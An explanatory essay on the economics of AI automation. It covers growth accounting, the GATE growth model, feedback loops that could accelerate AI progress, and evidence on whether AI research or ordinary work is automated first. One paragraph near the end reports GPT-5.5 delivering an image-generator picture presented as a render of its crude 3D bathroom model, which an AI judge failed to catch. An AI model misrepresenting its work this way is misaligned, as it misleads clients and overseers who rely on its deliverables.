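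Past growth is a weak guide to how valuable automated research would be. An input's contribution to growth is roughly its elasticity multiplied by how fast the input grows. At an elasticity of 0.12, research contributed about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth because research inputs grew only about 3% a year. If AI made them grow 30% a year, the same elasticity would give more than 3 points. Research's share of growth could therefore exceed its past share of a fifth. But cheap AI labour would also raise the contribution of ordinary work, and this calculation doesn't show which contribution would be larger.

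### Objections on the forums and Barnett's replies

Barnett posted the essay on LessWrong, where one commenter broadly agreed with its conclusion but with almost none of its reasoning. The commenter argued that human limits hold back research in ways that past data can't reveal. Scientists can keep only a few things in mind at once, can do only a few hours of hard thinking a day and take nearly three decades to raise and train. AI would remove these limits, so the commenter thought it was a mistake to treat AI as just more of the same researchers.

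This strengthens the case against extrapolating from the past, though it doesn't favour research as clearly as the commenter supposed. The commenter also pointed out that few people can understand an innovation well enough to fit it into a company's existing work. If this shortage holds technology back, automating managers, technicians and trainers may speed up progress as much as automating scientists.

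The commenter also argued that the money spent automating ordinary jobs one at a time could instead pay for a hundred thousand artificial researchers, who would then automate a hundred thousand tasks. Erdil and Barnett answer that research on AI would soon run short of chips for experiments. If it didn't, the dispute would partly be about how to assign credit. If automated researchers halved the cost of running an agent and insurers responded by using twice as many agents, the national accounts would record the gain in insurance, even though the research made it possible.

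Barnett made a similar point when another reader asked whether curing all disease, ending ageing and solving energy wouldn't be worth more to him personally than broad automation. He replied that he was comparing broad automation with explicit R&D, not with technological progress as a whole. Progress also needs infrastructure, tools and the many workers who build, run and distribute what researchers invent. On this view, automating construction, manufacturing and hospital work would contribute a great deal to a cure for cancer. In their essay, Erdil and Barnett predict that even when AI does all R&D, it would speed up science mainly by doing the other work that experiments rely on.

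This reply makes the thesis more precise, but also narrower than the essay's title. Barnett defined it as the claim that automating R&D alone would raise economic output by much less than automating the rest of labour. Few of his critics had denied that. Automating one small part of the economy could easily add less than automating everything else, even if each AI researcher added as much as several AI clerks.

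The same reader asked Barnett whether he believed in superintelligence. Barnett said he expects AI eventually to match or surpass people at virtually everything they can do, and that he didn't see why this should count against his argument. The two views are compatible, because ordinary work has the advantage at an elasticity of 0.12 even in the table's last row, which describes a world with vast amounts of AI labour.

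Erdil and Barnett argued that software libraries, laboratory equipment and AI coding tools already automate parts of R&D, and that none of them has made science much faster. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to treating research as either automated or not, and replied that AI coding had only recently become good and that most organisations had not yet adapted their hiring or working methods to it. On AI research, METR's findings at Anthropic favour the commenter. We can't infer from them whether drug or battery research has accelerated too, because laboratory work depends on far more than code.

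### Why the result does not settle who gains power

Barnett's definition is about economic output, and the accounting does not measure who controls that output. If AI doubled the labour available to two rival countries, each country's output would rise by 52%, but neither would gain on the other. Conversely, research can help to win a conflict while hardly affecting the growth figures, as wartime codebreaking did.

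Broad automation can also create an advantage if one country has much more of it than another. The elasticity of 0.6 helps estimate how much richer that country would become. To estimate its advantage, one would also need to know why its rival automated less and how long the rival would stay behind.

The Effective Altruism Forum respondent who ranked strategic research above broad automation as a source of national power expected competition between countries to push them towards strategic research. The respondent conceded that this would probably require the government to play a key part in deciding which industries get AI, and that this may not happen. If it doesn't, AI will go to whoever pays most, and Erdil and Barnett's point about uncaptured value suggests that this will mostly be ordinary businesses.

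### Mechanize and its founders since the essay

Neither Erdil nor Barnett appears to have published a revision of the accounting, or to have said in 2026 that the year's evidence changed his mind about it. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), their latest joint essay on a related subject, replies to critics who believe that the company's work will destroy the world, and is not about where AI's economic value will come from.

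In 2025 they also expected change to be slow. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives 2055 to 2060 as Erdil's median date for US economic growth above 5% a year. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, whose host has invested in Mechanize, Erdil was asked why full automation of remote work should take another 30 years after such rapid progress. He answered that no existing trend could be used to date it. In *You Better Mechanize*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the company's strategy followed logically from its founders' beliefs, but that those beliefs were wrong, especially the belief that AI able to do everything people do was far away.

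The growth accounting depends on elasticities rather than dates, so it doesn't require a long wait before research is fully automated. The practical advice does depend on timing, because a company can earn a great deal from office work if decades of partial automation lie ahead, but has much less time to do so if full automation of research is two or three years away.

Mechanize itself is trying to shorten the interval before AI can do ordinary work. Its founders wrote in April 2025 that most of the value of ordinary labour was still out of reach, because AI models were unreliable, handled long contexts badly and couldn't carry out long-term plans. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) blame these weaknesses more on a shortage of suitable training data than on a shortage of ideas. They propose training models first on records of professionals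 at work, then by reinforcement learning in simulated workplaces much richer than existing ones. A model trained this way might eventually learn on the job from its own successes and failures.

Another contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum has argued that a system needs a source of problems to become good at solving them, and that slow, expensive real-world work is the only source. If that is right, even a developer that cares only about research would have to deploy its models widely. Mechanize's plan depends on simulations being a good enough substitute for real-world work, at least at first. If they are, a developer could train its models in many of the skills of ordinary work without ordinary customers.

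Mechanize sells these simulated workplaces to the leading AI developers. It currently focuses on software engineering, the part of AI research that AI already does best. So although the company was founded on the view that most of AI's value will come from ordinary labour, its products are for now helping to automate AI research.

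## How growth models connect deployment, computing power and research

Growth accounting treats the causes of growth separately, so it can't show how they reinforce one another. If AI does more of the world's work, output rises, and some of the extra output can go toward chips and research that make AI better. Economists study this feedback with growth models, which are sets of equations for calculating each year's economy from the previous year's.

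In March 2025 Epoch AI published a model of this kind, *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model; Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025). It has three linked modules. The first converts spending on chips and research into effective compute. The second determines which tasks that compute can automate and how much AI labour it can supply. The third, a macroeconomic module, calculates world output, part of which pays for more chips and research. Barnett was also a main contributor, so GATE can't count as independent support for the essay that he and Erdil published the same month.

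### From money to effective compute

In GATE, effective compute grows at a yearly rate with three parts:

growth in effective compute = growth in software efficiency − depreciation + (new chips ÷ existing chips)

By default, the model assumes that computing capacity wears out or becomes obsolete at a rate of 30% a year. A software improvement works on every chip at once, but a better chip design helps only the chips made afterwards. An owner who only replaced worn-out chips would have the new design in about a quarter of their chips after a year.

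Software efficiency, S, follows the Jones equation, with money in place of researchers:

growth rate of S = θ × (research spending)^0.14 ÷ S^0.32

*GATE* sets the constant θ (theta) so that S grows at 70% a year at the start of 2025. Doubling spending on software research speeds up progress by about 10%, but each doubling of S slows it by about 20%, so spending has to rise almost fivefold to keep up the same pace while S doubles. *GATE* starts from a return of 1.25 for research labour, above the threshold of one, but the return is only 0.44 when measured in money, because the model assumes that 1% more money brings only about 0.35% more research labour. Research on chips follows an equation of the same form, with a return of about 1.8.

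Progress also slows as software efficiency approaches a ceiling. The paper's table of defaults lists this ceiling as 10,000 times the starting efficiency, but the accompanying explanation gives 100,000.

Buying chips in a hurry costs extra. Let Q be the existing stock of computing capacity, H the capacity that a dollar buys at an unhurried pace, and x the yearly additions as a share of the stock. With the default values, the yearly bill is:

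spending = Q ÷ (8 × H) × [(1 + 2x)^4 − 1]

Adding half the existing stock of computing power in a year costs nearly four times as much as adding it gradually, and doubling the stock in a year costs ten times as much. The cost exponent is high because the supply chain is hard to expand. A chip factory, for example, takes about 1.6 to 2.2 years to build.

### Which tasks AI can do and how many digital workers do them

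*GATE* ranks all the tasks in the economy from easiest to hardest. The size of the largest training run determines how far up the ranking AI can automate tasks. AI can also automate harder tasks by using more inference compute, up to 100,000 times as much per task. By default, multiplying inference compute by some factor has the same effect as multiplying training compute by the square root of that factor, so the maximum increase is equivalent to a training run about 316 times larger.

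In the paper's model, AI can do 10% of tasks at the start. That share does not rise until training compute, including the gain from letting AI think longer, reaches about 10^30.5 effective operations. Each further tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points, until AI can do all tasks at 10^36.5. That is 63 billion times the compute of the largest training run at the start of 2025. The 10^36.5 figure comes from an estimate that Cotra made in 2020 by comparing AI with the human brain and with evolution, and the paper gives a range of 10^33 to 10^41.

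Inference compute determines how many "digital workers" do each task. A digital worker is enough AI to replace one person:

digital workers on a task = inference compute assigned to it ÷ compute needed per worker

A worker on the easiest task needs about 10^15 operations a year, and a worker on the hardest needs 10^24. The AI chips of early 2025 could perform about 10^28 operations a year, enough for ten trillion workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest, even if a model existed that could do it.

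If a task calls for a training run ten times larger than the biggest so far, AI may still be able to do it, but each AI worker needs a hundred times as much computing power to run. A larger training run reduces the computing power each worker needs, but it uses chips that could already have been running AI workers.

### From automated work to output and new investment

The macroeconomic module combines labour with ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines:

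output = A × W^0.65 × K^0.35

K is capital, A is productivity (held constant), and W is the combined work of people and AI across all tasks. GATE calculates W with a CES formula in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.61, so the tasks that AI can't do limit output, no matter how many digital workers do the rest.

The table shows the highest output AI could support at each stage, as a multiple of output when people do everything. It assumes unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks and follows GATE's default assumption that displaced workers move to the remaining tasks.

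| Share of tasks automated | Capital fixed | Capital grows with output |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 5.8 |
| 70% | 7.3 | 21 |
| 90% | 45 | 345 |

Each step is worth more than the one before, partly because the same number of people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If displaced workers never found other work, the last figure in the right-hand column would be about 34.

An imaginary planner then divides the output between consumption, chips, chip research, software research and ordinary capital, and divides the chips between training and inference. The planner aims to maximise people's consumption over the long run, with next year's consumption counting about 5% less than this year's. Spending on chips and research reduces consumption today but allows more later, so the planner invests heavily if automation is close.

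Once AI can do every task, the economy can add workers the same way it adds machines, so labour is no longer scarce. In models like GATE, where the number of workers and machines can grow but there are no new inventions outside AI, growth then tends to level off at a high rate instead of speeding up forever. GATE also includes a final physical limit, the heat that the planet's computers could release without serious environmental harm.

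### What the default settings imply for growth and investment

*GATE* presents its runs as illustrative graphs and gives no headline growth forecast in its text, but its default values allow a rough calculation. World output starts at $110 trillion and spending on AI chips at $200 billion, or about 0.2% of output. Spending on chip research starts at $100 billion and on software research at $5 billion.

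At that rate of spending, new chips add about 128% a year to computing capacity. Adding 70% for software and subtracting 30% for depreciation gives effective compute a growth rate of 168% a year, which is more than a fivefold annual increase when compounded continuously. After depreciation, the chips alone grow about 2.7-fold a year, not far from the recent rate of 3.3-fold that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Raising chip spending tenfold, to $2 trillion, would only about double the rate of expansion, because expanding faster costs more per unit of capacity.

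If effective compute kept growing fivefold a year, AI would take over about another 11% of all tasks each year. Sustaining that growth in compute would require steadily higher spending as software gains became harder to find. If digital workers were plentiful on the automated tasks, going from 30% to 50% automation would take just under two years, and output would grow by about 36% a year during that time, even with no extra capital. If displaced workers found no other tasks, output would grow by about 21% a year. The world economy has recently grown by about 3% a year.

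Growth of this kind follows more from the assumptions about automation than from what is known about the economy. If full automation took 10^41 operations instead of 10^36.5, the same growth in compute would automate tasks more slowly, and the planner would have less reason to invest early.

The default planner knows in advance how much compute each stage of automation will take, but real investors don't. An optional setting makes the planner consider that automation might stall before it is complete, which lowers or delays investment. Another makes the planner underestimate the returns to research by a factor of eight (the paper allows 2 to 20), to imitate companies that capture only part of the benefit. Erdil and Barnett's essay also relied on this gap between the total benefit of research and the part companies capture.

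### Why GATE cannot settle the dispute

In *GATE*, productivity, A, stays constant, so an AI system can do a chemist's work but can't discover a material that makes every factory more productive. The paper acknowledges that this may make its results too conservative. Including such discoveries would often lead to infinite consumption, which the method for finding the planner's best choices can't handle. *GATE* can't be used to show that broad automation is worth more than research, because it gives research outside AI no effect on productivity.

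GATE includes AI research, but only as something money buys, and doesn't track whether people or AI systems do the work. The model therefore leaves out the event that matters most in the research view, which is AI taking over AI research. A user could imitate that event only by changing the returns to research spending.

GATE's defaults, including its ceiling on software efficiency, also nearly rule out full automation without new chips. Even with the maximum amount of extra thinking, automating every task requires a training run of about 10^34 effective operations. With software at its ceiling of 10,000 times its starting efficiency, the chips of early 2025 would supply 10^32 effective operations a year. Together, they would need a century to complete that run, or ten years with the higher ceiling of 100,000.

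Forethought's simulation of a software intelligence explosion placed the ceiling between a million and 10 quadrillion times the starting efficiency. This differs from *GATE*'s figure partly because Forethought counts capability gains as software, but *GATE* also calls its own figure highly speculative and allows a range from 50 to 100 million.

GATE has a single planner instead of companies, prices and profits, so it can't show who would gain from AI or whether a developer would keep its best model to itself. The planner can also pool all the world's chips, which makes progress faster than it would be among competitors. With the longest thinking time, automation starts to spread after a training run of roughly 10^28 operations. The largest run of early 2025 used about a two-hundredth of what the world's AI chips could do in a year. The planner could reach 10^28 within a year by training one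 model on all of them.

In reality, nobody can take over competitors' chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that training compute has recently grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. At those rates, the largest training run would take about two years to reach that scale. Any advantage for one developer would have to arise among competitors who keep their own chips, and GATE was not built to describe them.

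### Three channels that add together

The model by Cunningham and colleagues includes feedback from both AI research and AI revenue. It builds on *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a theory of economies with several research sectors. In that theory, progress in one sector can help research in another, and higher output funds more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

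In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors led to a singularity within six years, meaning that growth in the equations became infinite. Once software research is automated, then, little automation elsewhere may be needed to produce such growth. But the simulation assumes full automation of software research, and its result holds despite bottlenecks only if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

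Cunningham and colleagues reduce the theory to a sum, in which each "effect" is an elasticity. AI progress keeps speeding up if three channels add up to more than one:

- **Research:** (effect of efficiency on capability) × (effect of capability on yearly improvement) ÷ β
- **Training compute and data:** (effect of capability on output) × (effect of training compute on capability + effect of data on capability)
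- **Compute for research:** (effect of capability on output) × (effect of experimental compute on yearly improvement + effect of inference compute on yearly improvement) × (effect of efficiency on capability) ÷ β

Yearly improvement means the yearly rise in algorithmic efficiency, and β in the Jones equation measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The research channel is the feedback loop within a developer whose stock of chips is fixed. In the training compute and data channel, revenue from customers funds a larger or better-trained next model, which could happen even if nobody found a better algorithm. The remaining channel combines both loops, because revenue from customers buys chips that researchers use to develop and test new methods.

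The following numbers are purely illustrative, with β set at 0.25.

| A 1% rise in | raises | by |
|---|---|---|
| algorithmic efficiency | capability | 1% |
| AI capability | yearly improvement in algorithms | 0.15% |
| AI capability | output | 0.125% |
| training compute | capability | 1% |
| data | capability | 0.6% |
| experimental compute | yearly improvement in algorithms | 0.4% |
| inference compute for research | yearly improvement in algorithms | 0.2% |

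The research channel contributes 1 × 0.15 ÷ 0.25, or 0.6. Training compute and data contribute 0.125 × (1 + 0.6), or 0.2. Compute for research contributes 0.125 × (0.4 + 0.2) × 1 ÷ 0.25, or 0.3. The three add up to 1.1, though each is well below one.

The channels can be added together because each number is the further percentage rise in capability that a 1% rise eventually produces through that channel. In the example, the total is 1.1, so 1% more capability leads to a further 1.1%, which leads to a further 1.21%, and so on. Growth would slow if researchers got no additional chips, which would reduce the total to 0.8, or if AI were only half as good at raising output, which would reduce it to 0.85.

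The 0.6 in the example is close to a real estimate. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, productivity rises 9% per index point where 15% was needed, which implies a research channel of about 0.59. They have not calibrated the other two channels, which depend on five other elasticities. Studies give a fairly good estimate of one of these, the effect of training compute on capability, but there is little evidence on the other four.

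A company's progress could therefore be speeding up as long as its supply of chips keeps growing, even if its research channel is still too weak to sustain acceleration by itself. METR's findings at Anthropic are consistent with this but don't prove it.

### What could weaken the channels

The formula assumes that 1% more output leads to 1% more yearly investment in each kind of compute and in data. In practice, a rush to buy chips raises their price. In GATE, the extra cost depends on how fast the stock of chips grows relative to its size, so adding the same number of chips costs less when the stock is larger. This extra cost slows the loop but doesn't change whether the total exceeds one. A lasting shortage of electricity or land would be more serious, because each additional dollar would buy less computing power no matter how long companies waited.

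Developers can also make AI better without making it much more useful to customers. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output. AI may advance fastest on tasks with easily checked answers. The research channel would then grow stronger while AI's effect on output stayed small, and the other two channels, which depend on that effect, would stay small too.

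Some algorithms, on the other hand, are worth little without more compute. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues consider the formula:

capability = training compute × (algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller)

If efficiency is 100 and training compute is 10, capability is 100. Doubling efficiency leaves capability at 100, but doubling training compute to 20 raises it to 400. Real algorithms are less extreme, but the more they resemble this case, the more a developer needs revenue or funding to benefit from its own research.

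### Running the loop inside one company

Cunningham and colleagues note that output in this model can mean the revenue of one AI company instead of GDP. They consider it self-evident that the loop is already running at the company level. Because one company is small compared with the world economy, it can usually grow without greatly changing the prices of what it buys.

Better capability can also raise one company's revenue much more than it raises GDP. If an insurer switches to a slightly better agent from another developer, that developer gains the whole contract, while GDP barely changes. If every developer improved equally, this gain would disappear, and each company's earnings would depend on how much new work AI could do and how much of the value customers kept. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that consumers' benefit from AI chatbots is substantially larger than the companies'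 revenues.

Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but so far AI has raised measured productivity much more slowly. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Even if that forecast is right, a developer could keep expanding for years by winning a larger share of a small market.

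A developer doesn't have to wait for revenue to buy more chips. Output in the growth model can be the developer's whole budget, most of which still comes from investors. The loop then depends on how much more money investors provide when the developer's AI models improve. Investor funding makes the loop faster, because investors can pay for chips years before customers do. It also makes the loop less secure, because a company may have to stop expanding if investors lose confidence, even while its models are still improving. Cunningham and colleagues found no credible estimate of how a developer's financing costs respond to its models' capabilities.

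The company's loop can't grow faster than the economy forever. If spending on AI chips started at GATE's $200 billion and doubled every year, it would equal all of today's world output after about nine years. Long before then, AI would have to make the economy much larger, or spending growth would have to slow. Cunningham and colleagues call this possibility "running out of GDP."

### How quickly each channel works

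The research channel is the fastest because a better algorithm can run on chips the developer already has, although testing an idea and training a new model still take time.

The other channels take as long as it takes to raise money and turn it into computing power. A company with cash can rent existing chips fairly quickly if it can outbid other users. When all developers want more chips at once, somebody has to build data centres and eventually chip factories, which adds years. Local opposition can add further delay, and Cunningham and colleagues report that opponents forced the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They left economic feedback out of their calibration partly because these larger loops are slower.

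However, slower loops may be more likely to sustain acceleration. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates the chance that each of three loops could do so by itself at about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These estimates are judgements supported by qualitative arguments, and they assume that AI has already automated AI research.

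Forethought thinks progress is even more likely to accelerate if all three loops work together. A burst of software progress that would otherwise fade within a year or two could then continue if it raised enough money, early enough, for new chips to arrive before it ended.

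## Whether AI research is automated before ordinary jobs

The order in which AI automates different kinds of work affects how much the research loop and the deployment loop can strengthen each other. If AI does most office work before it can do AI research, developers will have large revenues and many more chips by the time their research is automated. If AI research is automated first, the research loop will start with roughly the money and chips that developers have now. In 2025, forecasters disagreed about which would come first. By December 2026, AI had changed AI research more than it had changed most other jobs, though it had not fully automated either.

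### Why ordinary jobs might come first

Erdil and Barnett disputed the idea that AI would "first automate science, then automate everything else". They accepted that the reasoning models of the time were suited to verbal, logical and mathematical work, such as writing reports, coding and proving theorems. But researchers also run long projects, coordinate with colleagues, operate complicated software and often handle equipment. Erdil and Barnett argued that by the time an AI system can do all of that, AI will probably have taken over a large share of ordinary jobs.

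Erdil and Barnett's main example was the medical scientist. O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations, lists 14 tasks for the job. They guessed that six of these need only abstract reasoning, including writing journal articles, applying for grants and teaching. Among the five most important tasks, only standardising drug doses and manufacturing procedures qualified. The most important task was following safety procedures when handling toxic materials. They then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, label the tasks of 12 common research occupations, and found that much of the work involved physical handling or managing complicated projects.

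The labels are rough. For example, Erdil and Barnett counted conferring with health departments and industry as abstract reasoning, although they also say coordinating with other people is one reason research is hard to automate.

A more serious problem is that a medical scientist is a poor stand-in for an AI researcher. AI researchers don't handle tissue samples or toxic materials, and they do nearly all their work on a computer. Many ordinary jobs also require physical presence. Retail workers, one of the essay's examples of a more common job, have to stock shelves. If physical work is what delays automation, AI research should be automated before retail work. Only the points about long projects, coordination and independent action apply to AI research, and they also apply to many office jobs.

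The prediction also compares automating all of research with automating only part of the workforce. AI must be able to do even the hardest research task to take over research completely, but it can replace a large share of the workforce by doing only the easier jobs. Research could therefore be fully automated later, even if a typical research task were no harder than a typical office task. The research loop depends on when AI starts to speed up research, which can happen long before AI does all of it. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled while people still chose most of the ideas.

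### Why AI companies might automate their own work first

Daniel Paleka (2025) predicted the opposite in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*. He argued that companies racing to lead in AI will first train their models in skills that speed up their own research, because faster research makes every later skill easier to add. Until then, they have little reason to automate other work except to earn or raise money.

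Paleka argued that between about 2019 and 2023, training on huge amounts of internet text made models better at almost everything at once. Since then, more of the gains have come from carefully chosen data and practice tasks, so a model improves most at whatever its developer chooses to train it on. He expected AI research to be automated steadily, because companies would work on it continuously. A teacher or novelist would notice little for a while and then see much more abrupt change. He thought that for a year or two, public models would perform far below their potential on work unrelated to AI research.

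Many routine tasks in AI research also suit this kind of training. Agents can turn a researcher's instructions into code, start experiments, fix small faults and alert someone when a run goes wrong. These tasks take up a lot of researchers' time, and a program can score many of them. Staff do them on a computer, so a company could record its own employees' work and train models to imitate it. It is harder to train models to choose which ideas to pursue, because it can take a long time to find out whether an idea was good.

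Paleka pointed out that coding agents were almost the only competent agents in 2025. This fits his theory, but it also fits a simpler one. A developer with no interest in research would still have started with code if it followed Erdil and Barnett's advice to automate well-paid work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) notes that the US has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median salary of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs paying around $70,000. Multiplying jobs by pay gives about $226 billion a year for software and $25 billion for writing.

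So we can't tell from progress in coding which prediction is right. More useful evidence would come from skills that help AI research but have few outside buyers, such as monitoring a training run, and from skills that customers pay for but that do little to improve AI, such as drawing floor plans.

### How much of AI research AI can do

O\*NET's entry for computer and information research scientists has just 15 broad tasks, too vague to show which parts of AI research a model can do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), published in June, proposes a more detailed list of over sixty tasks in six categories. One category, for example, covers running things, and includes monitoring training runs, keeping large clusters of chips working and keeping models available to users. Epoch's staff rated how far current AI automates each task, using this scale:

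| Rating | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Occasionally convenient, for example to look something up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, but a person does most of it |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

The ratings are the staff's own judgements, and the article doesn't combine them into an overall score. A total would be hard to interpret because AI systems doing research may never need to do some of the listed tasks, such as writing memos to summarise results for colleagues, and may need to do new things that no person does today. Epoch also doesn't know which tasks AI would have to take over for an intelligence explosion to begin. The list is more useful for working out which parts of the job a given test result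 covers.

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported on the performance of the company's own agents. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models.

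Paleka's theory would predict the success with training runs, since hardly anyone outside AI companies needs that skill. The failures at inference coding show the theory's limits. Faster inference would let OpenAI serve more customers and run more agents on the same chips, so it has a strong reason to train its agents for this work, but they still fail most of the time.

OpenAI is also willing to pay a great deal for automated research. Udinmwen reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents. Over 250 working days that would come to almost $6 million, more than any insurer would pay to automate one claims handler.

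AI is weaker at research tasks that depend on judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's time-horizon tests with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving exponentially on some capabilities but lagged on judgement. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, a normal part of AI research, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

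Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than experts in TasteVal, but that test had a way to score progress. The pattern also fits Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about a quarter of its AI research work in August. On Epoch's scale, much of AI research is probably around 2 or 3, with some routine parts at 4.

Erdil and Barnett's description of research fits the evidence better outside AI companies. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific use, and scientists followed up on the model's output after about a third of requests. This suggests AI mainly helps these scientists with desk work while people still prepare the samples and run the instruments, though chat records can't show what happens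 at a laboratory bench.

### What AI can do in ordinary digital work

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. Professionals spent over 6,000 hours on them, or about 25 hours per project, for more than $140,000 in total. An agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work, which human judges compare with what the professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

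When the index came out, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Better working arrangements contributed to the rise to 15.8%. In the July tests, for example, a separate agent criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it.

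This is some evidence against Paleka's prediction that developers would neglect skills unrelated to their research. Redesigning an engagement ring or animating an advertisement for a tree surgeon has no obvious use in AI research. Either developers trained for such work anyway, perhaps because customers pay for it, or skills they developed for other purposes transferred to it.

In the index, the Center for AI Safety also found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. This casts doubt on the idea that research must be automated late because its projects are long. The agents took minutes to finish some art and coding jobs that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game. Still, a 25-hour project is short compared with research that takes months.

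Even a perfect score wouldn't mean that AI could replace freelancers altogether. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. Somebody has already found the client, agreed what the client wants and collected the files, which is a large part of the work in many jobs.

### Effects on firms so far

AI has changed most firms much less than these scores might suggest. In the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment. On average, respondents expected AI to raise their firm's output by only 0.8% over the next three years. The survey predates the strongest models of late 2026.

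Many of these firms could still have been using AI, since an office where everyone drafts emails with a chatbot may produce no more than before and employ the same number of people. But executives would probably have noticed if AI had displaced workers on a large scale, so the survey contains no evidence that the highly disruptive waves of automation Erdil and Barnett expected had begun.

Their essay predicted that these waves would come before a large acceleration in science and technology. For AI research, that order now looks wrong, because the pace of progress at Anthropic doubled without them. The prediction could still come true for laboratory science and for the full automation of AI research. But Benjamin Todd's extrapolation suggests that AI could plausibly take over AI research by the end of 2027. If it does, the prediction would hold for full automation only if AI took over a large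 share of the general workforce first, within about a year.

AI may be able to do the work even if its effects on firms are small. Epoch AI noted in February that GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic work tasks, while AI's economic effects remained muted. One reason is that a buyer pays for failures as well as successes. In the Remote Labor Index, professionals charged about $580 for an average project, and the July tests allowed Claude Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If it used the whole budget every time, trying it on 100 projects would cost a client $15,000 and save about $9,200 on the 16 or so it completed properly. By this rough calculation, the client would be better off hiring professionals from the start.

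At a 41.3% success rate, the same $15,000 would save the client about $24,000. The client breaks even at a success rate of about 26%, which the best model passed sometime between July and November 2026. Agents often spend less than the full budget, so some clients could have saved money earlier. But the calculation leaves out the cost of checking the work, which can be considerable. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture that was supposed to show its 3D model of a redesigned bathroom. It had made the picture with an image generator, and the model itself was crude and misshapen, which only someone who opened the 3D file would notice. When the Center for AI Safety had an AI judge check the work, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted only 6.3%.

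Firms may need months or years to reorganise around what models could do in late 2026, which gives those that deploy early a chance to get ahead of competitors. AI developers face less delay because their staff can use a new model before customers can and are unusually good at spotting its mistakes. AI research could therefore change before other work even if models were no better at it than at other work and no company had prioritised it in training.

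### When better algorithms do not make AI more useful elsewhere

The research loop could accelerate while AI improved only slowly at most other jobs. This would happen if the gains were mostly in what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, and much less in the broad capabilities that raise output.

They think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is the more likely kind in the near term. It would probably extend to other work whose results are easy to check, including much of mathematics and software. A developer can generate endless practice problems for such work, but may lack the data to teach a model to run a sales team or settle a dispute between colleagues.

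Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on the carry-over, meaning the percentage by which they rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. With A for algorithmic efficiency and Ȧ for its yearly improvement, as before, the condition is:

(effect of A on Ȧ) + (effect of A on narrow capability) × (effect of narrow capability on Ȧ) + (change in carry-over) > 1

The last term is the percentage change in the carry-over for each 1% rise in efficiency. If the carry-over stays constant, the term is zero, and progress in broad capabilities accelerates whenever algorithmic progress does. If the carry-over shrinks as algorithms improve, the term is negative.

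Suppose the first two parts of the sum come to 1.05, as in the earlier example of a self-sustaining loop, but the carry-over falls by 0.1% for each 1% gain in efficiency, which brings the total to 0.95. After ten doublings, efficiency is growing about 41% faster than at the start, while broad capabilities are growing about 29% more slowly. Customers then see the models improve at ordinary work at a slowing rate, even though researchers see progress accelerate.

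Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that algorithmic efficiency has a roughly constant effect on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But that index is based on benchmarks, which favour work with checkable answers. The Remote Labor Index is closer to a measure of broad capability, and its rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year suggests that gains were carrying over to self-contained digital projects in 2026. It can't show whether they also carried over to the less clearly defined parts of a job. GDP and company profits can't show this yet either, because slow adoption would keep both low even if the gains carried over strongly.

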